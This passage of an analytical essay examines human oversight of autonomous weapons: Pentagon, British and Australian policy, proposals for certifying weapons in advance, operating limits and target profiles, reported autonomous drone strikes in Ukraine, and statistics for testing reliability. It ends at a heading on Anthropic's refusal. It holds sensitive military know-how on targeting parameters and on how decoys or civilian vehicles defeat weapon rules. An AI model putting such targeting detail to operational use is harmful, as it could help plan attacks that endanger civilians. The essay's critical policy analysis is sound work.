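The argument for the campaigners' wording, which requires human control, is that "appropriate" judgement sets no minimum. The department that wants the weapon also decides how much judgement is appropriate, and all of that judgement may happen before anyone knows what the weapon will encounter. Human control would let someone respond if a bus pulled up beside the targeted radar. The campaigners have the stronger argument on this point, though their wording would rule out some useful weapons in places where this could not happen. A state could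 also adopt their wording and then define it loosely.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the US military's official procedure for deciding what to fire at, without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of future war and enemies' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

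A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the department's new network of AI agents would keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

The doctrine and the statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. But the official's assurance is hard to reconcile with weapons already in service, such as the Phalanx. It is true only if "AI technologies" excludes older software or "critical operational decisions" excludes the choice of individual targets. The assurance also goes further than the directive, which does not require a human in the loop.

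The doctrine changes less for an overseer than the headlines suggested. AI that acts under human monitoring can still be supervised. Only the "completely autonomous" systems would clearly be released from supervision, and the chapter does not exempt them from senior review. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but does not provide them.

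### Britain and Australia

The British defence ministry uses two terms for the human role. JSP 936, its rulebook for dependable AI, required "appropriate human oversight" in its November 2024 version. The ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), aims for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The policy allows this involvement to be real-time supervision or setting a system's operating parameters beforehand.

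Britain has therefore adopted the campaigners' phrase while leaving room for roughly what the Americans allow. An overseer who set the munition's operating area, duration and target library might satisfy both policies. NATO's principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, are also close to the American position.

In 2019, Australia described its "system of control" to the UN expert group. It argued that a military controls a weapon through successive layers, from legal review and training to targeting procedures and rules of engagement, and that control at the moment of attack is only one of them. This accurately describes how armed forces work, but the early layers cannot be adjusted in response to events, so a long list of them can make it hard to notice that no one can intervene at the end.

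### Certifying a weapon in advance

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller takes the argument for early control further by proposing that people certify a weapon in advance instead of controlling each attack. His case rests partly on people's poor judgement in combat. In *The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argued that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier, while real soldiers are subject to fear, fatigue, anger and bias. Away from combat, certifiers can run a weapon through thousands of trials, study its mistakes and refuse to approve it.

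A case from Afghanistan supports the premise about human error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon twenty hours into a firefight in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire, but it fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still concludes that people must keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, because machines calculate but do not judge. The episode gives little support to the idea that a person on the spot will decide correctly, but it does show a person taking responsibility at once, which a certificate cannot do.

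The main objection to certification is that a certificate becomes outdated as engineers update the software and the enemy changes tactics. Even a weapon that stays the same can become much more dangerous. Suppose a munition recognises 95% of hostile radars and wrongly matches 2% of other transmitters. In trials with 20 of each, it would make about 19 correct matches and 0.4 wrong ones, so roughly one match in fifty would be a mistake. If the enemy then kept all but two radars silent in an area with 50 other transmitters, the same munition would make about 1.9 correct matches and one wrong one, so about a third of its matches would be mistakes.

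The directive partly anticipates this. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The services must also monitor for changes that call for more testing. These rules work only if someone notices the change and reports it, and the evidence on that is discouraging. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including weapons and other tools. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but officials who don't know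 whether their project will be monitored have probably not planned for it.

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a September 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lets officials grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. Time limits are a sensible way to keep approvals from becoming outdated, because they force someone to look at the system again. The memo also forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This saves work, but it relies on people noticing a material change without the review that might have revealed it.

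A certificate would be much more useful to an overseer if it listed the software version, the trial conditions and a renewal date. It could still support only part of the decision, because certifiers, like legal reviewers, cannot know who will be near the target at the time of an attack. Heller's proposal is therefore most convincing where there are no bystanders or their numbers hardly vary. In those cases, the certificate should also state that condition.

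### Deveraux's rules for using the weapons

Approving a weapon does not settle who may launch it or after what preparation. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) identifies this as the gap in the Pentagon's policy. Deveraux argues that debates about the "loop" focus too much on the last moments of a strike. In Deveraux's view, people are always in control in the sense that they design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it.

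The proposed framework has four parts:

- **Certification** applies to people. The staff who plan missions and the operators who launch the weapons would need special training and a recorded qualification, and one organisation, such as the Army's artillery or aviation school, would take charge of the subject.
- **Authority** belongs to a commander whose trained staff has completed the normal planning for a lawful attack. Deveraux holds that this planning supplies the appropriate human judgement, as it does for other destructive munitions, and warns against reserving the decision for unnecessarily high ranks.
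- **Restrictions** would include some general limits on targets and situations, but most would come from a checklist that makes planners set limits for each mission.
- **Accountability** would require units to report and investigate unintended engagements. Deveraux suggests a shared database of mishaps, like the one the military keeps for aviation safety.

The framework would give the overseer of the radar hunt a much clearer procedure than the directive does. A qualified planner would have to justify the hundred square kilometres and the half hour, and a named commander would approve them. Accountability would be harder to achieve. The munition destroys itself and any record it carries in the attack, and the jamming prevents it from transmitting one. Investigators might have only the settings, the data from the flight out and the wreckage.

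The part on authority is the most open to challenge. It treats good planning as sufficient, as do those who think a commander can judge an attack at launch, so it is only as strong as the commander's knowledge of the area. Deveraux supports it with precedents, including mines, which armies have long left to kill without direct supervision. But many mines have killed civilians long after the fighting ended.

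Deveraux's preference for lower-ranking commanders has a practical basis, because a distant general may know less about the box than the officer facing it. But that officer may also be more eager to destroy the radars. A reasonable compromise would let the local commander release the munition within limits a superior had set beforehand, and require a superior's approval to exceed them.

The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command could make this separation harder to keep. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it running by October 2027, with some of the powers of an armed service. Under the directive, the services generally develop weapons and submit them for review, while combatant commanders use them. Special Operations Command already does both, but a command charged with building unmanned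 systems quickly will have an interest in getting them approved.

### Are unsupervised weapons worth having?

Patrick Walker doubts that armed forces could make good use of a truly unsupervised weapon, even if it had every approval. In *War Without Oversight* (2019), a doctoral thesis at the University of Buckingham, Walker argued that such a weapon would have to pursue its commander's aims in unforeseen situations. Engineers would therefore have to express those aims in code, keep the weapon's internal picture of the battlefield accurate, and control what it learned. These functions depend heavily on one another, so changing one can disrupt the others. Walker concluded that the compromises needed to field the weapon would badly reduce its military value, and that the law should require meaningful human control in all violent engagements.

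Radar-seeking missiles are a counterexample to Walker's argument, since air forces keep buying them. The argument is much stronger against a weapon that would have to interpret a mission than against one that follows a fixed rule for half an hour. It is also partly a claim about the software of 2019. Software has improved greatly since then, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still said in 2026 that AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

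However good the software becomes, commanders cannot send new orders to a munition that is out of contact. Commanders change their plans, and friendly troops move into areas that were empty an hour earlier. If a ceasefire began in the twelfth minute of the radar hunt, the munition would keep searching because the order to stop could not reach it.

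## Whether the system suits the targets, the place and the time

The same weapon can be acceptable at sea and unacceptable in a town. In open water, few objects resemble a warship, few civilians are near one, and an overseer who surveyed the area an hour ago still has a fair idea of what is in it. In a town, an ordinary truck may look like a missile launcher, civilians live close by, and a survey can be out of date within minutes. The overseer therefore has to judge the weapon together with its surroundings. The main ways to match the weapon to its surroundings are the target profile and the operating limits.

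### What each limit controls

An autonomous weapon attacks when its sensors detect something that fits its target profile. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a profile can consist of the shape, heat or radar signature, speed and direction of a type of military vehicle. Anything that produces the same readings can trigger an attack. In the radar hunt, the munition would dive at an enemy radar that friendly troops had captured and switched on.

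Operating limits are the bounds people set on the weapon's use. The UN drafts list four, and each controls something different:

- The limit on target types determines which objects can set off an attack. It therefore affects how easily the weapon confuses targets with other things, and how likely a target is to become civilian again before the strike.
- The limit on area determines what the weapon can find. A boundary that leaves out a main road may exclude most of the civilian vehicles.
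- The limit on duration determines how much can change after the overseer's last look.
- The limit on the number of engagements caps the damage from a repeated mistake. If a weapon takes buses for troop carriers, a limit of one engagement means that it destroys one bus instead of ten, but it makes the first attack no more accurate.

The ICRC (2022) also proposed limiting the situations of use, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects. It reports that armed forces have so far used most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and that a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. But it also sees forces widening the range of targets and situations.

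In the ICRC's view, whoever activates the weapon has to be satisfied that every attack it might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time before the weapon stops. Tighter limits make this demanding standard easier to meet. If the overseer of the radar hunt cut the box from 10 km by 10 km to 5 km by 5 km, and the search from thirty minutes to ten, they would have a quarter of the ground to assess for a third of the time, or about a twelfth of the original task.

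### Accuracy in a crowded area

Suppose the enemy keeps its radars switched off, so the overseer sends munitions that look for radar vehicles with a camera. There are 10 radar vehicles in the box. The software recognises 95% of the radar vehicles it sees and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for them. If it examines every vehicle once, the share of its matches that are wrong is

wrong share = (0.01 × civilian vehicles) ÷ (0.01 × civilian vehicles + 0.95 × radar vehicles)

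The answer depends heavily on the traffic:

| Civilian vehicles in the box | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share of matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 400 | 9.5 | 4 | about 30% |

With 400 civilian vehicles in the area, a munition that dives at the first match it finds has a roughly 30% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. To reduce that to 5% without clearing the roads, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to one in 800.

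Shrinking the box lowers the share of strikes that are wrong only if the overseer leaves out ground where civilian vehicles are common and radar vehicles are rare. If both kinds of vehicle are spread evenly across the box, halving it halves the number of wrong strikes but also the number of right ones, and 30% of the strikes are still wrong.

A longer search can raise the risk of a false alarm, because the munition may scan the same vehicle several times. If each scan had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, ten scans would have a nearly 10% chance of producing at least one. The real increase is probably smaller, since software that classifies a vehicle correctly once will tend to do so again. Still, an overseer told that the false-alarm rate is 1% should ask whether that means per vehicle or per scan.

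American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, faced an extreme version of this problem in Iraq in 2003. In the first 30 days of combat, there were 41,000 aircraft sorties and only nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have been expected to counter. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* takes these figures from a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary. If every sortie had passed a battery once, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real attacks.

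SpaceNews reported that one Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado, killing both airmen, and another hit a US Navy aircraft. The board still called the Patriot's performance in missile defence a "substantial success", since a system can stop most missiles and still endanger other aircraft. Along with the ratio, missing equipment contributed to the loss of the Tornado, as the battery that shot it down was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive.

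### How quickly knowledge of a place goes out of date

So far the traffic has stayed constant, but an overseer also has to allow for people who arrive after the last survey. Suppose a reconnaissance picture shows nobody near a radar, and civilians arrive there at random, twice an hour on average. The chance that nobody has arrived after *t* hours is *e*<sup>−2*t*</sup>, which is about 85% after five minutes, 72% after ten and 37% after thirty. By the end of the half-hour search, someone has probably arrived.

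The period in which someone could enter the area begins at the last observation, which may be well before the launch. If that observation is already fifteen minutes old when the munition begins its search, the chance that nobody has entered by the end of the search falls to 22%.

An overseer can also use the calculation to work out how long a search may last. To have at least a 90% chance that no civilian has arrived, the overseer can rely on the picture for about three minutes where civilians come twice an hour, but for about two and a half hours where they come once a day. An overseer could therefore have good reason to allow a long search in a desert but refuse a short one on the edge of a town.

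Real arrivals are not random, because many people may come at once when a shift ends, a market opens, or shelling elsewhere sends a hundred families down the same road. The overseer will usually have to guess the arrival rate, and the guess may be poor when fighting has disrupted normal life. But even a rough guess is enough to rule out some searches. If the true rate were half the assumed one, the chance that nobody had come after thirty minutes would still be only 61%.

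### Why targets should be military by nature

The ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, partly because other targets, like the bus that returns to civilian service, can change their legal status during the search. A tank remains a military object wherever it goes, but a hotel is a military objective only while troops are staying in it, and a bridge may become one because enemy forces are about to cross it. Whether a hotel or bridge is a lawful target depends on how people are using it or intend to use it, and a target profile is badly suited to detecting this.

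The ICRC's second reason is that sensors can usually distinguish such objects more easily. A weapon that recognises the sonar signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one looking for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well attack the same model of truck carrying families away from the fighting. The restriction reduces false alarms as well as the risk that a correct identification goes out of date.

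An enemy who knew about the restriction could move troops in civilian pickups, which autonomous weapons would have to leave alone. Supervised weapons could still attack the pickups, but heavy jamming may prevent any from reaching them. Armed forces may well resist the rule for this reason, but that doesn't make software more reliable at telling a pickup carrying troops from one carrying civilians.

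Restricting the system to targets such as tanks is not enough by itself. It does not protect people standing beside a tank, and poor software may still mistake a tractor for one. A wrecked tank may also match the target profile, even though destroying it would bring no military advantage.

The restriction appeared in the UN expert group's December 2025 draft but was gone by July 2026. In August, the ICRC asked for a one-line clause to restore it. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). For now, each government decides whether to adopt the restriction.

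### Can air-defence rules govern autonomous weapons?

Armed forces already have a method of adjusting permission to fire to the place and the time. Air-defence commanders declare a weapons control status for a particular area and period. The U.S. Army (2020) recognises three in its air-defence manual:

- Under weapons hold, units may fire only in self-defence or when a proper higher authority orders it.
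- Under weapons tight, the normal status, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement.
- Under weapons free, they may fire at anything that nobody has positively identified as friendly.

A crew must leave an unknown aircraft alone under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free.

In an essay republished by Blaze Media, Will Thibeau, who directs a military programme at the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes governing autonomous weapons in the same way. The responsible commander would set a status for each weapon, and doctrine would allow the permissive statuses only where targets are easy to distinguish from everything else. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, with large warships and little civilian traffic, a weapon could operate under "tight" or "free". In central Tehran it would operate under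 "hold", and a person would authorise each attack.

Weapons hold, which allows firing only when ordered or in self-defence, is the easiest status to apply to autonomous weapons because it keeps them under supervision. A munition that lost its link over a city could not receive an order to attack, so it would not attack. The self-defence exception would need rewriting, however, because it makes sense for a crew whose lives are in danger, but much less for an uncrewed vehicle that detects something moving towards it.

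Weapons tight is more difficult. In the Army's system, commanders with identification authority judge whether an aircraft is hostile by set criteria, such as whether it is attacking or fails to return a friendly code. An unsupervised munition identifies targets itself by comparing what it detects with its target profile. It could follow a weapons-tight order exactly and still destroy all four civilian vehicles in the crowded box, because its software would have classified each as hostile.

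Weapons free would be unlawful in most places on land. Civilian trucks do not transmit friendly codes, so a weapon under this status could attack all 400. The law requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that such objects are civilian. Merchant ships raise the same problem at sea. The Taiwan Strait is a busy shipping route in peacetime, so Thibeau's example works only once the merchant ships have left.

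A control status also relies on someone being able to receive a change of orders. A commander can switch a battery from "free" to "hold" over the radio, but a munition whose communications are jammed keeps the status it had at launch. Under the manual, when a unit loses all communications, the commander of the firing unit takes full responsibility and continues under the existing rules and status, but a munition has no commander on board to do this.

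Thibeau's argument about responsibility is stronger. A control status is, in the essay's words, "a decision with a name and an owner", unlike a threshold buried in software. Thibeau adds that the public already trusts commanders to set these statuses for human crews. But American forces had used them for decades when the Patriots hit friendly aircraft in 2003, so their record supports using them to assign responsibility more than to prevent misidentification. They would be most useful with the operating limits attached. An overseer given only "weapons tight" has to guess those limits, whereas an engineer can put "weapons tight, for these two radar signatures, in this box, until 14:30, one engagement" into the settings and an investigator can check it afterwards.

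### The test near Bakhmut

In 2024, Ukraine reportedly sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut with orders that resembled "weapons free". The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the test to *New Scientist* in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The drones flew towards the battlefield and then switched to software that searched for targets inside a defined area, according to Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. They sent back no video. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) reports that at least two soldiers died.

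The planners relied mainly on the limit on area, since the drones were to attack whatever they found inside it. A well-chosen area might have kept civilians out of danger, because some stretches of a front line contain only soldiers. But no boundary can exclude a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. The planners needed a limit on target types. If they had restricted the drones to objects that are military by nature, the drones could have attacked guns and vehicles but not people.

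Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), which places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, treats the report as unconfirmed. The account comes from a man who makes drones and has an interest in how capable they seem. It is unclear how large the area was, who checked it for civilians, and whether the software could recognise a soldier or attacked anything that moved. Without video from the drones, investigators would struggle to establish what each one took for a target, or whether any of the dead had been trying to surrender. Kokhanovskyy said the company had not repeated the trial. Ukraine's armed forces have since tested in Crimea other systems that select their own targets, and nobody had reported deaths from those attacks by late August 2026.

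### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. The Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators it relied on believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a particular place, and that onboard software then picks the final target, in this case propane tanks.

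As evidence, the experts reported that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. About six flew together, and none transmitted a radio signal. They carried Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of target it had been trained to recognise.

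The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get round a building near the gas station and exploded there, according to The Insider.

Three of the four operating limits were already tight. The area was a single gas station, the drone could attack only once, and it had to choose its target only in the last part of the flight. The fourth, the ICRC's limit on target types, would have ruled out the mission because propane tanks at a gas station are not military by nature. The ICRC's proposal to keep these weapons away from civilians would also have ruled it out, since people can be expected at a gas station in a city.

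The drone seems to have failed at steering rather than at telling people from propane tanks, so better recognition software would probably not have saved the three people. A pilot with a video link might have flown around the building or broken off the attack. But if the drone had hit the propane as planned, the explosion could have killed just as many. The drone's autonomy may explain where it exploded, but whoever chose a gas station as the target had already put people there at risk.

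Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and that it is therefore hard to hold anyone responsible under laws built around individual intent. That argument applies to the final choice among the tanks, but the operators also selected the gas station, and a court could examine that decision without knowing anything about the software. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the tanks at one named station might count as a specific group that the operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

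The evidence also has gaps, and it comes from one side in the war. The reporters photographed minicomputers in the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but weaker evidence that software chose the tanks, since a drone could fly to a fixed point without a radio link. The code supports the claim that software chose them, but this relies on Ukrainian experts' description of the code. It is unclear whether the Russian planners had a military reason to attack the station, or whether they considered who would be there.

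## What testing can show about reliability

The calculations for the crowded area assumed software that mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for radar vehicles. A failure rate means little without the conditions under which it holds, so before relying on one, an overseer needs to know how testers arrived at it and whether it applies to the mission.

### A rate for a particular mix of situations

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the failure rate of a self-driving car as the chance that it fails in a scenario picked at random from those it will meet in use. Common scenarios therefore count for more than rare ones. If there are only a few kinds of situation, the rate is a weighted average:

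failure rate = sum, over all kinds of situation, of (share of encounters × failure rate in that kind)

Suppose the munition in the radar hunt errs in 0.1% of encounters with ordinary transmitters and 5% of encounters with decoys. If one encounter in ten is with a decoy, the overall failure rate is about 0.6%. If the enemy then sets out enough decoys to make up 60% of encounters, the rate rises to about 3%, even though the software hasn't changed.

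The overseer should also ask what counted as a failure. A munition can dive at the wrong object, which may kill bystanders, or ignore a real radar, which leaves the aircraft exposed. Engineers can usually reduce wrong dives by requiring a closer match, but the munition will then ignore more real radars. A single combined failure rate doesn't show how they balanced the two errors.

### What a clean record proves

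Suppose a weapon fails in a proportion *p* of trials and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

With 95% confidence, then, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a single death. They advised using it for more than 30 cases, since the approximation is rougher for small numbers. The exact formula gives these requirements:

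| Claim about the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 |
| Under 1% | 299 |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 |

Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. To claim a rate under 1%, testers need about 300 trials if there are no failures, 470 if there is one, and 630 if there are two.

"95% confidence" that a weapon fails in less than 1% of trials means that a weapon with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 trials only about 5% of the time. The chance that a weapon that has passed is better than that also depends on how good such weapons usually are, so it can be below 95%. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 prototypes fail in 1% of trials and the other 100 fail in 0.1%. About 44 of the worse prototypes and 74 of the better ones would pass 300 trials, so more than a third of those that passed would be the worse kind.

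### Are the trials independent?

If testers fly the munition 300 times over the same ten transmitters in one valley, and it always treats a given transmitter the same way, they have tested only ten cases. Ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is under 26%, at 95% confidence.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain why failures tend to cluster. Difficult conditions persist, so a self-driving car that runs into them may make several mistakes in a row. An early error can also corrupt a program's internal state and make later errors more likely. Jamming could make a munition's failures cluster in both ways, because it may last the whole flight and a position error it causes in the fifth minute may remain in the twentieth.

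Salako and Zhao found that assuming test results are independent sometimes leads to suitably cautious claims about the software's reliability. They also found that a perfect record can give less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, whereas a run without failures is consistent with both a reliable program and one that fails in bursts the tests have not yet reached.

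An overseer can roughly check this assumption by asking how many different places, days, transmitters and kinds of interference the trials covered. If they covered only ten sites on two days, the total number of trials greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

### Do the tests resemble the battlefield?

Developers commonly split one set of data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) describe in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. If the data consist entirely of pictures of European farmland in summer, the test pictures will show that too. A score of 95% then shows that the software can recognise new pictures of the same kind, but gives very little evidence of how it would perform in a desert in winter.

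Software that learns from examples can be brittle, meaning that it can lose accuracy quickly outside its training conditions, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. The software may have relied on something that happened to appear with the target in the training pictures, such as the colour of the ground around it. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe a subtler case, in which a weapon is trained on data from many climates but field-tested only in temperate Europe. Engineers who keep adjusting it until it does well in those tests may make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included tropical conditions.

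That example is hypothetical, so it shows how accuracy can fall but not by how much. Even a moderate fall would matter. In the crowded area with 10 radar vehicles and 50 civilian ones, 5% of the matches were wrong. If new terrain cut the share of radar vehicles recognised from 95% to 70% and raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%, the munitions would make about seven correct matches and two wrong ones, so 22% of the matches would be wrong. An overseer would have to test the munitions in the new terrain to learn whether the real figures are close to these.

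Realistic trials are expensive, especially for a weapon that destroys itself. Testers can fly the seeker without a warhead. They can also run thousands of trials in a simulator, but then they have to show that the simulator resembles the world closely enough. Zhao and colleagues say that there are still no rigorous methods for measuring this resemblance and using it to estimate risk.

Testers can also concentrate on difficult situations, such as decoys and bad weather. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but the number found is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers could fix dozens of those without making the software noticeably more reliable. To estimate a failure rate from tests in difficult situations, testers need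 to know how common those situations will be in the mission, which depends partly on the enemy.

### Would anyone notice a failure?

On a test range, testers know where every transmitter is, so they can spot most mistakes. Mistakes are much harder to spot in combat. If the munition finds nothing and destroys itself after half an hour, there may have been no radars in the search area, or it may have missed some. If it attacks, the explosion destroys much of the evidence. An overseer who trusts the munition because it seemed to work last week may know only that nobody reported a problem.

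If people notice only half of all failures, 300 missions with no observed failures support a claim that the failure rate is under 2%, not under 1%. The correction is easy when the share of failures that go unnoticed is known, but that share is usually unknown.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss the same difficulty with a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, that does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise, and the simulation may not show whether the car needed to brake.

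They also show that a record can be too coarse even if it includes every failure. In their example, a log of 50,000 decisions contains two false alarms and two missed dangers, but a less detailed log would show only four failures. Assessors using the less detailed kind of record can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to allow for the missing detail. For a weapon, "four failures" could mean four overlooked radars or four attacks on civilian transmitters.

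### When to test again

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the version of the software that testers ran. If a failure in the 250th trial leads engineers to repair the program, the count should in principle start again, because the 249 clean trials were run on a different program. If developers submit twenty versions, each with a 1% failure rate, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will by luck complete 300 trials without a failure. An overseer should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed.

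Three kinds of change should trigger new tests:

- **An update.** This includes a new target library or match threshold as well as new code. Engineers can replay stored sensor recordings through the new version overnight, which is cheap and catches many accidental changes. But the recordings contain only past conditions, so some live trials are still necessary.
- **A new theatre.** Different terrain, weather, civilian vehicles and radio traffic change the mix of situations. Testers may be able to keep their results for parts that do not depend on the place, such as the fuse, and repeat those for recognition and navigation.
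- **Enemy adaptation.** Decoys, new camouflage and changed radar signals all reduce the value of earlier results. Colijn and Podar give new uniforms as an example. The enemy will not announce the change, so someone has to look for it in intelligence reports and in the weapon's recent results.

For changes that nobody notices, test results could carry a fixed expiry date, like the time-limited approvals for counter-drone systems.

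Full retesting after every change can be impractical. If a system is updated every two weeks, repeating a series of 2,995 trials for each update would require more than 200 trials a day. Salako and Muhammad point to statistical methods that count earlier operation as evidence about a changed system, provided the assessor has grounds to believe that the change made it no worse. That belief is reasonable for a small repair to one component. It is much harder to justify after engineers retrain a recognition model, because retraining can alter the model's response to pictures unrelated to the fault they wanted to fix.

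### Many copies of one program

A low average failure rate can hide the risk of a disaster if many weapons run the same software. Suppose an army launches 1,000 identical drones a day, and each has a 0.1% chance of attacking a wrong target. If their failures are independent, the army should expect an average of about one wrong attack a day. It should expect more than five in a single day less than once every thousand days.

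Now suppose that all the wrong attacks have a common cause, perhaps an unusual haze that makes the software mistake buses for troop carriers. The haze appears on one day in a thousand, and on that day every drone fails. The average is still 0.1%, or one wrong attack a day, but the army would see none for years and then a thousand in one day.

Testing more copies on the same day would hardly help, because 1,000 drones flown in clear weather all face the same conditions. Even after 300 days of testing without a failure, there would be a 74% chance that the haze had never appeared. An enemy can also make many copies fail together, since a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. An update can install the same fault in every weapon overnight.

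Soldiers also make mistakes together, as when the Ranger platoon that Ramos led in Afghanistan fired at the wrong location. But a thousand soldiers in different places have different experience and different views of the scene, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake at the same time.

Operating limits can contain a shared failure if they cover the whole force. If a thousand munitions are launched together and each is limited to one engagement, the same fault could still affect a thousand engagements. A commander could send ten first, examine the results and then decide whether to launch the rest. This takes time, and it works only if something other than the munitions, such as a reconnaissance aircraft, can observe what they hit.

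### What tests can establish for learning systems

A test result supports a decision only if there is a sound argument that the weapon will behave in service as it did in the test. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) think this argument is the weak point for AI agents, which choose their own steps, sources and tools to pursue a goal. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, including that testers can bound what a system might do, that its behavior is repeatable, and that test evidence stays current. Agents weaken all eight. For instance, an agent that remembers earlier work is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated it.

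The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it launched its Agent Network for battle management in June 2026. According to Richard and colleagues, tests of such agents may meet every procedural requirement and still not justify conclusions about how the agents will behave in the field.

The review leaves out ordinary classifiers and rule-based software, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply directly to the radar-hunting munition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues treat the Harpy as an older kind of weapon with simple tracking functions and predictable behavior. Testers can list the signals in its library and try each one. An image classifier is harder to test because nobody can list every picture it will see, although it can stay unchanged after launch. An agent that plans its own attack would be even harder to test.

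Richard and colleagues think that testers could support narrower claims as their methods mature. For example, testers might claim that version 5.2 of a drone's software, against two named radar types, over farmland and without decoys, picks a wrong target in fewer than 1% of searches, instead of claiming that the drone is reliable. An overseer could then compare each of these conditions with the mission. Richard and colleagues also propose making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty and stating the conditions under which the evidence expires.

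Colijn and Podar conclude, more pessimistically, that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons, partly because nobody can measure a danger they have not thought of. That limit also applies to aircraft and medicines, which people approve for limited uses and keep monitoring. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a very low failure rate based on a short series of tests, but it does not show that testers can learn nothing about a fixed program in a narrow task.

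### Anthropic's refusal

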